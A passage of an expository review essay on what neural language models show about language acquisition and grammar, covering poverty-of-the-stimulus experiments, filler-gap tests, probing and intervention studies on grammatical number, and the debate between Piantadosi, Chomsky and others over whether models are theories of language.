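Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, found that the training objective makes a large difference to how networks generalize. They trained small transformers from scratch on 50,000 statement-question pairs and 50,000 copying examples of the same design. Earlier experimenters had scored networks during training only on the question they produced. Ahuja and colleagues compared that objective and three others with ordinary language modeling, in which the network predicts every word, including those in the statement. All five objectives led to nearly perfect results on familiar types of sentence. On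 the held-back questions, a network that follows the linear rule scores 0 percent and one that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100. The networks trained on language modeling averaged about 76 percent over five runs, and some runs reached 100.

The other objectives did worse regardless of network size. The best of them averaged 60 percent, and differed from language modeling only in not scoring the network on the statement's words. Language modeling was also the only objective that gave consistently good results on four further tasks, including German questions and subject-verb agreement. It worked for GRUs too, which suggests that McCoy and colleagues' mostly negative results were due to the objective as much as the architecture.

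Transformers can learn a hierarchical rule even when a linear rule looks simpler. Ahuja and colleagues propose that this happens because a learner predicting every word needs a grammar for whole sentences, and a grammar with phrases can describe a noun phrase once and use it for both subjects and objects. They wrote competing grammars for their agreement data and scored each for brevity and fit. Hierarchical grammars scored better where transformers generalized hierarchically, and a linear grammar scored better in a case where they didn't. This is a correlation, but it suggests that transformers are biased toward compact descriptions of the data, and not necessarily toward phrases as such.

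These experiments refute the strong claim that a learner must be built to consider only hierarchical rules to choose a hierarchical rule from ambiguous examples. But the experiments differ greatly from a child's situation, because nobody gives children statements paired with the corresponding questions, and real speech is far messier than sentences from a 66-word grammar.

### Fillers and gaps

In "I know who you talked with yesterday", the word "who" is a filler for the gap after "with". A filler normally requires a gap, so "I know who you talked with Mary yesterday" is ungrammatical. A gap also requires a filler, so "I know that you talked with yesterday" is ungrammatical too. Some phrases, called islands, do not allow a gap inside them even when there is a filler. For example, "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is grammatical, but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not. Adults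 seldom if ever tell children about islands, yet children respect some of them by the age of three or four.

Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2021), in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, measured how a filler changes the probabilities a network assigns later in the sentence. The networks gave gaps a higher probability after a filler, even at a distance, and this effect weakened inside islands. Wilcox and colleagues took the results as evidence against the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument for filler-gap dependencies.

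Lan and colleagues accept the results for simple sentences but tested two harder patterns, in which a second gap rescues a forbidden one. The first sentence in each pair is grammatical:

- Parasitic gap: "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon" and "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon"
- Across-the-board movement: "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon" and "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy you soon"

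They generated thousands of such sentences and tested seven models. A model passed the direct test on an item if it made "soon" even slightly more probable than "you" after "annoy". GPT-3 passed on 40.9 percent of the parasitic-gap sentences and 71.6 percent of the across-the-board sentences. None of the other models passed on more than 18.1 percent and 30.1 percent, respectively.

The direct test may be unfair, because "you" is a much more common word than "soon". Lan and colleagues therefore added a relative test, which measures whether a filler makes the gap more likely than it would be without one. Suppose that after "who" a network's surprise is 4 bits at "you" and 9 at "soon", and that with "that" in place of "who" the figures are 3 and 12. The filler has reduced the disadvantage of "soon" from 9 bits to 5, so the network passes the relative test but fails the direct one. Most models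 did better on the relative test, but only GPT-3 and GPT-J, another large model, had convincingly high scores. By Lan and colleagues' estimate, those two were trained on as much text as a child would hear in 10,300 and 36,540 years, respectively.

Some of the test sentences classed as ungrammatical may also be acceptable. "Who John's talking to" can just about mean "the person John is talking to", and on that reading the parasitic-gap sentence is clumsy but acceptable. This cannot explain all the failures, because other test sentences use phrases such as "John's failure to dance with", which cannot be read that way.

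Failure is harder to interpret than success, because a network may be too weak to learn from text that contains enough evidence. Lan and colleagues addressed this by adding about 200 simple sentences, half of them with the double gaps, to 90 million tokens of Wikipedia and retraining a transformer. The table gives the percentage of test items it passed.

| Test | Original text | Enriched text |
|---|---|---|
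| Parasitic gaps, direct | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Parasitic gaps, relative | 14.4 | 65.5 |
| Across-the-board, direct | 13.7 | 35.8 |
| Across-the-board, relative | 56.7 | 97.2 |

The network could use direct examples, so its earlier failure was partly due to a shortage of them. But a better learner might find indirect clues in the original text that this one missed. Lan and colleagues, who trained only one network on the enriched text, call their support for the poverty of the stimulus tentative. Their criticism of Wilcox and colleagues is stronger. Success with simple gaps does not refute a claim about parasitic ones, because a learner's success shows only that the property it acquired can be learned.

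### Removing the evidence

Researchers can test whether a model learns from indirect evidence by removing the direct evidence before training. Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald did this in 2024 with the unusual English construction in "a beautiful five days". Their models still learned it better than scrambled variants, apparently with help from more common phrases like "a few days". That year, Abhinav Patil and colleagues applied the method to a range of grammatical patterns, including islands, and also found that models generalize from indirect evidence.

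In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) applied the method to data closer to what a child hears. Children hear an estimated 6 to 60 million words by the age of five. The researchers assembled collections of 10, 30 and 50 million words, about three quarters of them transcribed speech, and deleted the sentences that could decide between the right and wrong rules for questions and for reflexives. (In "The boy said the girl likes herself", the reflexive must refer to the girl.) They also tested islands and the contraction "wanna", which is fine in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?"

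The table shows how often transformers with GPT-2's design gave lower perplexity to the grammatical sentence in a pair. Guessing would score 50 percent. The 5-gram model, included for comparison, predicts each word from only the four before it. The 100-million-word text is unfiltered.

| Pattern | Transformer, 10M words | Transformer, 50M | Transformer, 100M | 5-gram, 10M | 5-gram, 50M | 5-gram, 100M |
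|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 72.2 | 81.5 | 58.3 | 61.4 | 63.9 |
| Questions | 55.7 | 53.8 | 51.9 | 60.7 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| Reflexives | 52.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 | 45.3 | 43.1 | 43.4 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 84.9 | 92.1 | 77.4 | 74.6 | 73.6 |

Yang and colleagues emphasize that the transformers scored above chance on all four patterns after only 10 million words. For questions, this is little evidence that they learned the hierarchical rule. The 5-gram model scored higher at every size and cannot represent that rule over a long subject, so local word combinations must be enough to beat chance on this test. The transformers' score on questions also fell as the text grew. The study therefore doesn't reproduce, with speech of the kind children hear, the success that Ahuja and colleagues had with artificial sentences. The results for reflexives and islands are better evidence of learning,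 since the transformers improved with more text and came to score well above the 5-gram model.

Deleting the decisive sentences made no consistent difference. With 50 million words, the transformers scored 65.1 percent on reflexives without those sentences and 62.1 percent with them. Whatever the networks learned about reflexives came mostly from other sentences. A linguist who counts only decisive examples will therefore underestimate how much can be learned from the text.

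Children still learn faster than transformers. They go from 57.5 percent correct on reflexives at about four to 89.4 percent at about six, although the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. Transformers reach such levels after training on far more text. GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes, scored 78.7 percent on the questions and 95.1 percent on islands, and GPT-5.4 scored over 90 percent on every type of sentence in the test.

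Current chatbots train on trillions of words. A learner who heard 11 million words a year, the rate that Lan and colleagues use, would need about 90,000 years to hear one trillion. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, infer from this gap that the models lack the inductive biases of human learners. Part of the gap may instead arise because children also get help from intonation, social cues and their physical surroundings. They do not need all of these, since blind children acquire language too, but text-only experiments cannot rule out their influence.

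In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on at most 100 million words, the best entries came close to the performance of models trained on trillions. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) report in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* that many of these entries did so by training on the same text hundreds or thousands of times. A child cannot go through the first five years of life repeatedly, so these results are better evidence of what information the text contains than of what a child could learn from it.

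### Choosing the network's biases

Children may learn language quickly because they have the right biases. Researchers can test candidate biases by giving them to a network and checking whether it learns faster. In one method, meta-learning, the experimenter draws many small languages from a chosen family and trains the network on each in turn, using only a few examples. After each language, the procedure adjusts the network's starting parameters to make the next one easier to learn. The final starting parameters bias the network toward languages of that family without encoding any particular one.

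*Not-So-Strange Love* (McCoy, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment that gave a network the biases of Optimality Theory, a generative theory in which languages differ in how they rank a shared set of constraints. This network learned new patterns of syllable structure from 100 examples, whereas standard networks needed 20,000. It also handled words longer than any in its training data. It could still learn patterns that the theory forbids, but needed far more data to do so, which means the theory's absolute limits had become biases that data could override. In 2025, McCoy and Thomas Griffiths extended the method to syntax by giving language models a preference for certain mechanisms from formal grammars.

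Flexibility is an advantage here because it lets researchers compare theories using the same kind of model. McCoy argues that neural networks can embody generative theories as well as usage-based ones. An experimenter can give a generative theory's biases to one of two identical networks, then train both on the same speech. Any consistent difference in how they learn is due to the biases.

These results are no evidence that children have the network's biases, because the experimenters chose those biases and the method would have installed others just as readily. Defenders of Universal Grammar can still welcome the results, since a network that needs a carefully prepared starting point to learn from 100 examples looks like support for innate knowledge. But evidence that children have these particular biases would have to come from comparing the network's progress and mistakes with children's.

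The biases that help may also be less linguistic than one would expect. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a transformer with 300 million parameters entirely on synthetic sequences. A new random program generated each sequence, so the network could predict it well only by inferring the pattern from the part already seen. They then fixed the network's parameters and gave it Wikipedia text in six languages, one byte at a time. Its average prediction loss fell from 8 bits per byte, the level of guessing, to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes. A million bytes of English is perhaps 170,000 words, or about six days of speech to a child at 30,000 words a day.

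The network had read no human language before the test, so a learner can predict text reasonably well after a short sample without prior exposure to any human language. The network also compressed DNA, music and audio better than standard compression programs, so a bias specific to language is unlikely to explain its success. However, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the settings of their random programs partly by how well the resulting network did on natural language, which built in some information about real languages. A network can also reach low surprise per byte without having learned grammar, since much of the reduction comes from predicting spelling and common words.

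Yang and colleagues tested three candidate biases at the 10-million-word scale, with uneven gains. They biased one version of the network to attend to words close together in the sentence's parse tree, first trained another on strings of nested brackets, and made a third favor recent words early in training to imitate a child's limited memory. The parse-tree network did best on broad tests of grammar and improved on questions and reflexives, but not on islands. Combining the bracket training with the memory limit helped with islands. None of these biases consistently closed the gap with children.

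### Possible routes and the actual one

Philosophers of science distinguish how-possibly explanations, which show how something could happen, from how-actually explanations, which identify what actually causes it. Suzuki and Sugawara apply the distinction to language models and compare them to Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of counters on a grid and moved any counter that had too few neighbors of its own kind. Even when the threshold was only about a third of a counter's neighbors, the grid separated into blocks. The model undermined the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice, although it resembles no real city and does not show why any real city is segregated.

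In the same way, language models can undermine beliefs about what learning a language requires, even if they don't resemble a brain. Suzuki and Sugawara argue that critics who dismiss the models for not showing how humans learn overlook this. They also argue that Piantadosi mistakes a possible way of learning language for the way humans learn it. Evolution might have given people a constraint that isn't necessary for learning language, because it makes learning faster or more reliable.

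An existence proof can nevertheless make an innate constraint less probable. Suppose someone thinks that children with the constraint would certainly learn the right rule and that children without it would have a 1 percent chance. Children do learn the rule, which favors the constraint by 100 to 1. If a network's success leads this person to raise the 1 percent to 50 percent, children's learning favors the constraint by only 2 to 1. The constraint may still exist, but the poverty of the stimulus would be only weak evidence for it.

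The more closely a network's situation resembles a child's, the more its success should raise the figure. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, therefore recommends experiments with realistic data and carefully controlled conditions, and considers the evidence so far tentative. Success in learning a 66-word grammar might justify raising the figure from 1 percent to 2, whereas a network that mastered questions after training on 30 million words of ordinary speech would justify a much larger increase.

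Mistakes can help distinguish a way language could be learned from the way children actually learn it. The GRUs that tended to move the main auxiliary to the front often left a copy of it behind, as in "Could his newt who can giggle could swim?", and English-speaking children do this too. But slightly more often the GRUs deleted the wrong auxiliary and produced "Could his newt who giggle could swim?", a mistake Crain and Nakayama never heard a child make.

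## What the inside of a trained network can show

A network's mistakes are indirect clues to how it works. Experimenters can also study its workings directly, because they can record every number it computes and change any of them during the computation. If premise 3 of the flexibility argument were true, and the only informative thing about a model were that it fits, we could learn nothing from such experiments.

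### The same output by different means

Two systems can give identical answers and reach them in different ways. Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, gives the example of the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...), in which each number is the sum of the previous two. An iterative program adds its way up from the first two numbers and reaches the thirtieth in 28 additions. A recursive program works out the twenty-ninth and twenty-eighth numbers separately, splits each of those tasks in the same way, and in its simplest form needs 832,039 additions. Both print 832,040, so a reader can tell which program ran from the code but not from the printout.

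Veres (2022), in *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*, makes a related point about grammar, using programming languages. Their syntax is phrase structure by design. John Backus of IBM took inspiration from Chomsky's grammars when he devised a notation for it. A typical rule in that notation lets a statement consist of "if", a condition, "then" and another statement, with or without "else" and a further statement. This line therefore has two possible structures:

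if A then if B then print 1 else print 2

If "else" goes with the nearer "if", the program prints 2 when A is true and B is false. If it goes with the first "if", the program prints 2 when A is false. The words come in the same order either way, so the designers of a programming language have to choose one structure, and programmers have to know which one.

Veres argues from the fact that language models can write working programs. If a network's success with English made it a good explanation of English that needs no grammatical rules, its success with code would make it the same kind of explanation of code. That is absurd, because a grammar defines what counts as correct code. Veres concludes that success with English is no argument against phrase structure rules in English.

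The proof works without a theorem about universal approximation. Networks master code, which is known to follow phrase structure rules, so their mastery of English would be no surprise if English followed such rules too. This is a serious problem for anyone who infers a usage-based theory from the networks' success alone. But it is not evidence that English has phrase structure, since the networks might have succeeded equally well if English had none.

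Pinker and Prince called a network implementational if its computations correspond to the symbols and rules of a grammar, and eliminative if they do not. Veres classes deep networks as eliminative, partly because the universality proof by Yun and colleagues gives a word a different vector in each context, so the word makes no constant contribution to the whole. But Yun and colleagues built the lookup table in that proof by hand, and training may produce something quite different. A word's vectors in different contexts can also share a component even though they differ overall. Finding out whether the vectors in a trained network have components that correspond to grammatical categories requires examining them.

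### Reading the internal states

At each layer, a transformer represents every token by a vector, which in small models has several hundred numbers. Researchers test whether these vectors encode a linguistic property by training a second, much smaller program, called a probe, to predict the property from the vector alone. A probe for grammatical number, for instance, trains on thousands of noun vectors labeled "singular" or "plural" and then classifies vectors it has not seen.

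Probes have the same flexibility problem. If the vectors preserve the whole sentence in some form, a powerful enough probe can learn to extract any property of the sentence, even one that plays no part in the network's computations. The probe would then succeed whatever the network was like, so by the logic of Premise 2 its success would be uninformative.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how serious this problem is. They probed ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, for parts of speech, using 45 categories. They then created a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels, which it kept in every sentence. Because the labels are random, a probe can do well on this task only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the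 part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech (% correct) | Random labels (% correct) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units labels parts of speech as accurately as any other, at 97.3 percent, but it does almost as well with random labels, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. A linear probe, which only computes weighted sums of the numbers in the vector, memorizes much less. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may only mean that individual words are easier to recognize there.

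*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the workings of networks, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes, but they can mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), control tasks made a new kind of probe look like the least selective one in the comparison, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a network's own representations cannot help with random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. Anything the probe memorizes adds to this count, just as anything a language model memorizes adds to the length of a compressed text when the receiver also needs a copy of the network.

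Even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is present, and the network might not use it. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found that some of the ways Pythia-70M, an open language model with 70 million parameters, marks plural nouns do not affect its choice of verb.

### Changing the number of the subject

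Experimenters can find out what a network uses by altering its internal state and checking whether its output changes. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, did this with BERT, a transformer that fills in blanks using the words on both sides. They gave it sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy" and compared the probabilities of "is" and "are". The experiment had five steps:

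1. They collected 4,000 of BERT's vectors for the subjects of sentences, balanced between singular and plural.
2. They trained a linear probe to separate the singular vectors from the plural ones. The probe's weights define a direction in the 768-dimensional space of vectors.
3. They removed that direction from the vectors, trained a new probe on what was left, and continued until they had up to eight directions.
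4. For each new sentence, they measured how far BERT's vectors extended along these directions and pushed them towards the opposite side.
5. They let BERT finish its computation from the altered vectors and checked which verb it favored.

If λ is a vector's position along one of the directions, the altered position is λ − αλ, where α sets the size of the change. Suppose λ is 3. Setting α to 1 moves the position to 0, which erases the information, and setting it to 2 moves the position to −3, which reverses the information. Erasing the subject's grammatical number should reduce BERT's accuracy on verbs to chance, about 50 percent, while reversing it should make nearly all of the verbs wrong.

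BERT chose the correct verb 91.7 percent of the time before the change. After Hao and Linzen altered every position at the eighth of its twelve layers, with α at 5, it chose the wrong verb 84.6 percent of the time. Random damage would have produced guessing rather than consistent errors. The change was specific to grammatical number. When applied to words other than nouns and verbs, it did not make BERT worse at predicting them, whereas a change along eight random directions raised perplexity by a factor of about 53. The main result was similar in 25 other versions of BERT, each trained from a different random starting point.

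The experiment also showed where the network represented whether the subject was singular or plural. In the sentence about the author, only "author" shows that the subject is singular. For sentences like this, altering the subject's vector alone in the lower layers reversed almost every choice, so the verb depended on the subject and not on the nearest noun, "teachers". In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" is a second clue, and altering the subject's vector alone had no effect. By the last layer, the information had moved to the position of the blank.

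This is strong evidence that BERT represents the subject's number and uses it, but weaker evidence about how BERT identifies the subject. All the test sentences follow one template, so a rule that the verb agrees with the first noun would have given the same results.

Interventions can also correct a network's errors. Millière describes an earlier experiment in which researchers took cases where an LSTM chose the wrong verb and improved its accuracy by shifting its internal state towards the correct grammatical number.

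Solinsky and Pakhomov used the technique on a question closer to linguistic theory. A grammar can treat number as binary, with one mark for singular and another for plural, or as privative, with a mark only for plural, so that singular is the absence of that mark. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that rewrites each vector as a short list of active features from a large inventory. When they removed the plural features from a plural subject such as "the men in the park", Pythia-70M produced singular verbs. Manipulating the singular features had less effect. They take this as a sign that the network represents number privatively, and they found similar results in two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. Both kinds of grammar describe the same English sentences, so measuring fit to those sentences could not have favored either one.

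Kallini and colleagues looked inside the networks they had trained on impossible languages. They ran a network on two sentences whose subjects differed in grammatical number, copied a vector from one run into the other, and checked whether the network now favored the other verb marker. The networks that had learned to put the marker four words or tokens after the verb tracked agreement in the same way as the control network, which had learned to put it directly after the verb. The only difference they report is that the control network began doing this sooner, after about 1,500 training steps. This supports the critics on one point, since brain scans suggest that people handle an invented counting rule differently from a rule of a real language, and GPT-2 apparently does not. However, the method shows where information about grammatical number travels, and it could miss a difference in how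 the networks count words.

### When any algorithm matches any network

Researchers want to go beyond single features and establish which algorithm a network follows. A common approach, causal abstraction, starts with a candidate algorithm that has at least one intermediate variable, such as "the subject is plural". The researcher looks for a map from the network's internal states to that variable. To test the map, the researcher changes the variable in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the network, and measures how often the algorithm and the network give the same answer. This percentage is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

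Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under certain assumptions, if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, a perfect one exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves it. The test then can't distinguish between algorithms that solve the task. They assume that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs always leave the network in different states, and that every layer has some state leading to each possible answer. They also assume that the network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

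Such a map exists if each input leaves the network in a distinct state, because the map can then work like a lookup table from each state to the value the algorithm would have computed for that input. When the researcher changes that value, the map can supply a state that leads to the answer the algorithm now requires. The map alone can produce the match between the network and the algorithm, so the network could be following any procedure.

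The theorem applies only to networks that solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that don't. One task was to continue "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The candidate algorithm checks whether the giver was the first or the second person named, and answers with the other name. Using a flexible map, itself a neural network, they matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained Pythia models with random parameters. The match was also near-perfect throughout the training of a model with 410 million parameters, although that model began to master the task only after about 3,000 steps.

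Limiting the map makes such a test informative again. One option is to allow only linear maps, as Hao and Linzen did. A linear map can rotate the axes of the space but cannot hold a long list of special cases. In the experiment with names, linear maps came close to a perfect match only when the 410-million-parameter model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. One reason to favor linear maps is that a transformer's layers begin by computing weighted sums of their inputs, so they can pick up linearly encoded information in one step. But there is good evidence that some of the information a network uses is not linearly encoded. Sutter and colleagues say that they find the linear hypothesis intuitively attractive here but cannot justify the intuition formally, and they recommend deciding case by case.

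Another safeguard is to test the map on cases of a different kind from those it was trained on. The flexible map failed when the test sentences used people's names that were absent from its training data. Language models are tested on new sentences for the same reason. Researchers should also try the map on a network with random parameters. If it matches that network just as well, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the match is no evidence about what the trained network learned.

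The flexibility argument is a serious objection to careless interpretability research, and Futrell and Mahowald cite Sutter and colleagues as a warning against finding structure that isn't there. It is a much weaker objection to the BERT result, because the map was linear, used at most eight of 768 dimensions, and worked on sentences that weren't used to find it.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

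A network can also predict very accurately without having the structure a scientist would look for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. On solar systems outside the training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions.

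In Newton's mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine what happens next. Vafa and colleagues call this information the state. To test whether the network relied on it, they made up 100 small tasks in which the right answer for each orbit was a simple function of its state. They trained a separate copy of the network on 100 examples of each task and looked at how it generalized. If the network relied on the state, the copies should have given similar answers for orbits in similar states in task after task. On the same tasks, the network did poorly compared with simple models that received the true state directly. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

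They also trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the search returned a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. Four other samples gave four other formulas, all as meaningless as the first. The same search found Newton's law every time when it was applied to the predictions of a model that received the true state.

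A similar experiment with the board game Othello suggests that a network may instead learn which next moves a position allows. A transformer trained on records of games chose legal moves 99.9 percent of the time, but when Vafa and colleagues trained it on new tasks, it tended to confuse different positions that allowed the same next moves. It had still learned a good deal about the board. After further training to identify which player had more pieces, it was right 95.6 percent of the time, against 75.4 percent for a transformer without the earlier training.

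Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with planets to the way Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, so the network had to learn which positions were close together, and it did so imperfectly. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training data to make the network more robust. They then varied how many earlier positions the network could use. With 100 positions, linear probes could read off the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly, and the force less well. With only two, the pattern was reversed.

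Over a short interval, a planet's next position is roughly twice its current position minus its previous one, plus a correction proportional to the force. A network given only the last two positions must therefore compute something close to the force. With a long record, a network can instead fit an ellipse and extend it, as Kepler did, and this gave better long-range predictions in the experiment. The original task did not require Newton's law either, because Vafa and colleagues had left out the pull of the planets on one another, which made every orbit an exact ellipse.

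These results give reason not to infer a text-trained network's grammar from its fluency, even on new sentences. Training rewards the network for making distinctions that help it predict the next token, and the network may blur the others. "I saw the man with the telescope" has two structures, depending on who has the telescope, but much the same words can follow either one, so a network might predict those words well without separating the structures. By contrast, a subject's number often determines the form of a later verb, so it is unsurprising that BERT tracks it.

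The results do not show that language models lack grammatical structure, because English text differs from lists of coordinates, and Liu and colleagues changed what the same type of network learned by changing its input. To run a comparable test for grammar, researchers could train a language model further on a few examples of an invented rule and check whether it generalized by phrases or by word order. The planet experiment is a counterexample to Premise 3 because it revealed something important that was not apparent from the network's almost perfect fit to new data.

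### Do hard problems have few solutions?

Even if researchers worked out how a network handles agreement, they would still need a reason to think that people handle it in a similar way. Futrell and Mahowald find one in the contravariance principle of Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins. An easy problem, such as sorting a list of numbers, has dozens of solutions, so two systems that solve it may have little in common. A hard problem has many constraints, and few solutions satisfy them all, so different systems that solve it should resemble one another.

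The best precedent comes from vision. In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that cells early in visual processing respond to edges. Decades later, engineers who were not trying to model the brain built networks to recognize objects in photographs, and the early layers of these networks also came to detect edges. In 2014, Yamins and colleagues showed that later layers corresponded to later stages of visual processing in primate brains. Futrell and Mahowald think language is similar, because anyone who uses it must store words, cope with new combinations and work fast. They point to studies in which the internal states of language models help predict activity in the brain's language areas.

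This argument can hold even if Premise 1 is true, because it relies on the difficulty of the problem, rather than limits on what the network could have learned, to narrow the options. Flexibility still weakens the argument, because a very large network has room for clumsy solutions, including long lists of special cases, that would take more resources than a brain has. The network and the brain also face different demands, because a listener cannot take in all the words of a text at once.

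Resnik doubts that convergence is likely, and bases the argument on three levels of explanation that the vision scientist David Marr distinguished in 1982. The computational level specifies what problem a system solves and why, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level describes the physical machinery. The two Fibonacci programs are alike at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level, even if they run on the same chip. Resnik finds language models clearly unlike people at the implementation level, since their designers long ago stopped imitating biology. Resnik adds that a single elegant theory at the computational level would still have to connect with the many specialized parts of a brain that evolution put together piecemeal.

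The main disagreement is about algorithms, which can differ between systems that do similar things. Sharks and dolphins hunt similar prey, for example, but sharks detect its electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Resnik also imagines two aliens who read nearly everything ever written, become brilliant conversationalists and let scientists examine their brains. He sees no reason to expect human mechanisms there. Medical researchers study influenza in ferrets because ferret lungs are already known to resemble human ones, not because ferrets perform well. Resnik also thinks language is hard because it breaks down into very different subproblems, whereas the convergence argument needs many demands on a single problem. Language models are still useful tools for tasks such as estimating how predictable each word is to a reader.

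In their reply, Futrell and Mahowald say that psycholinguists have exaggerated the division into subproblems, and cite evidence that people process sounds, syntax and meaning together. They would gladly study the aliens, and argue that if sharks with easily examined brains appeared, dolphin scientists would learn a great deal from them about what catching prey requires and whether a more abstract description covers both animals' methods.

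They are right that the sharks would be worth studying, which is enough to defeat Premise 3. But by using this example they concede most of Resnik's point. The scientists would learn how an animal can catch prey, but they would still have to study dolphins to learn how dolphins do it. Similarly, the brain studies alone do not show that people process language the way a network does, because comparing a network with a brain also requires a map between them, which needs the same safeguards as any other map.

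A trained network can supply a specific hypothesis to test on people. Speakers mistakenly say "The key to the cabinets are" more often than "The keys to the cabinet is". GPT-2 showed a similar weakness in Futrell and Mahowald's results, where all its errors came after singular subjects. A privative representation of number, like the one Solinsky and Pakhomov describe, marks plural nouns and leaves singular nouns unmarked. This could explain both patterns, because the mark on a plural noun that is not the subject can affect the verb by mistake. Psychologists had proposed much the same explanation for people in the 1990s. However, the network may have picked up the asymmetry from errors in its training text. Researchers could check this by retraining the network on text with those errors corrected.

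## Whether a trained network is itself a theory of language

A linguist who finds a hypothesis about grammatical number inside a trained network still has to state it and test it on speakers, so the theory is the linguist's. Piantadosi makes the stronger claim that language models are genuine theories of language, and better ones than generative linguists have produced. Collins used the flexibility argument against this claim.

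### Fitting parameters and comparing theories

Piantadosi imagines a physicist who does not know whether gravity weakens in proportion to distance, r, or to its square. The physicist can put both laws into one formula:

F(r, α) = α × 1/r + (1 − α) × 1/r²

Setting α to 1 gives the first law and setting it to 0 gives the second. At a distance of 2, the first law predicts a force of 1/2 and the second a force of 1/4. If the measured force is 1/4, the best value of α is 0, and the physicist has chosen between two theories by fitting a parameter. In Piantadosi's view, training a language model does the same on a vast scale. Each setting of the parameters is a possible theory, and training searches for one that predicts text well. The theory may be hard to read, but so is this version of the physicist's formula, which gives exactly the same forces:

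F(r, α) = (α(r − 1) + 1) / log((eʳ)ʳ)

Piantadosi notes that the physicist wrote both laws into the formula, whereas nobody writes candidate grammars into a network. Piantadosi relies instead on general-purpose building blocks, such as polynomials or the units of a neural network, which can represent almost any theory. But a sum of such blocks can match a law's values without containing the law. The polynomial 1 − 2(r − 1) + 3(r − 1)² is close to 1/r² when the distance r is near 1. At r = 1.1 both give 0.83, but at r = 3 the polynomial gives 9 and the law gives 0.11. Someone who fitted this polynomial to measurements near r = 1 would not have discovered how gravity works.

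Piantadosi has other reasons for counting the models as theories. They are precise enough to run on a computer, and they make predictions that researchers can compare with people's reading times and brain activity. They also do well on tests of grammar. A version of GPT-2 scored almost 90 percent on SyntaxGym, a standard collection of such tests. Proponents of minimalist grammars, the current form of Chomsky's theory, had apparently never submitted one to SyntaxGym.

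That comparison is uneven, because SyntaxGym scores the probabilities of words and a minimalist grammar does not assign probabilities by itself. Linguists could add them, and Futrell and Mahowald say this is easy. The evidence from brains is weaker than it first appeared. Piantadosi cites a 2021 study in which transformers predicted nearly all the explainable variation in neural responses to sentences. Murphy and colleagues, in a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, cite later work that attributes many such matches to confounds, such as a word's position in the text.

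Chomsky's main complaint is that the models offer no answer to "Why this? Why not that?" He compares them to a physical theory consisting of the words "Anything goes." Piantadosi replies that the answer may depend on how language evolved. If language took over brain systems that already predicted sequences, an architecture of this kind might explain the form that languages take. If the two evolved together, it might not. He adds that Newton's laws do not explain why those are the laws, and that Chomsky's own explanations likewise stop at merge, an operation that combines two elements into one, which Chomsky declares the simplest possible without comparing it to other simple operations.

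The point about merge is fair, but the comparison with Newton holds only in part. Newton's laws do not explain why they themselves are true, but they do explain why a planet's orbit is roughly an ellipse and not a square. Chomsky wants the second kind of explanation, for why languages have some patterns and lack others, and a network trained on English does not provide it.

### Strings and coastlines

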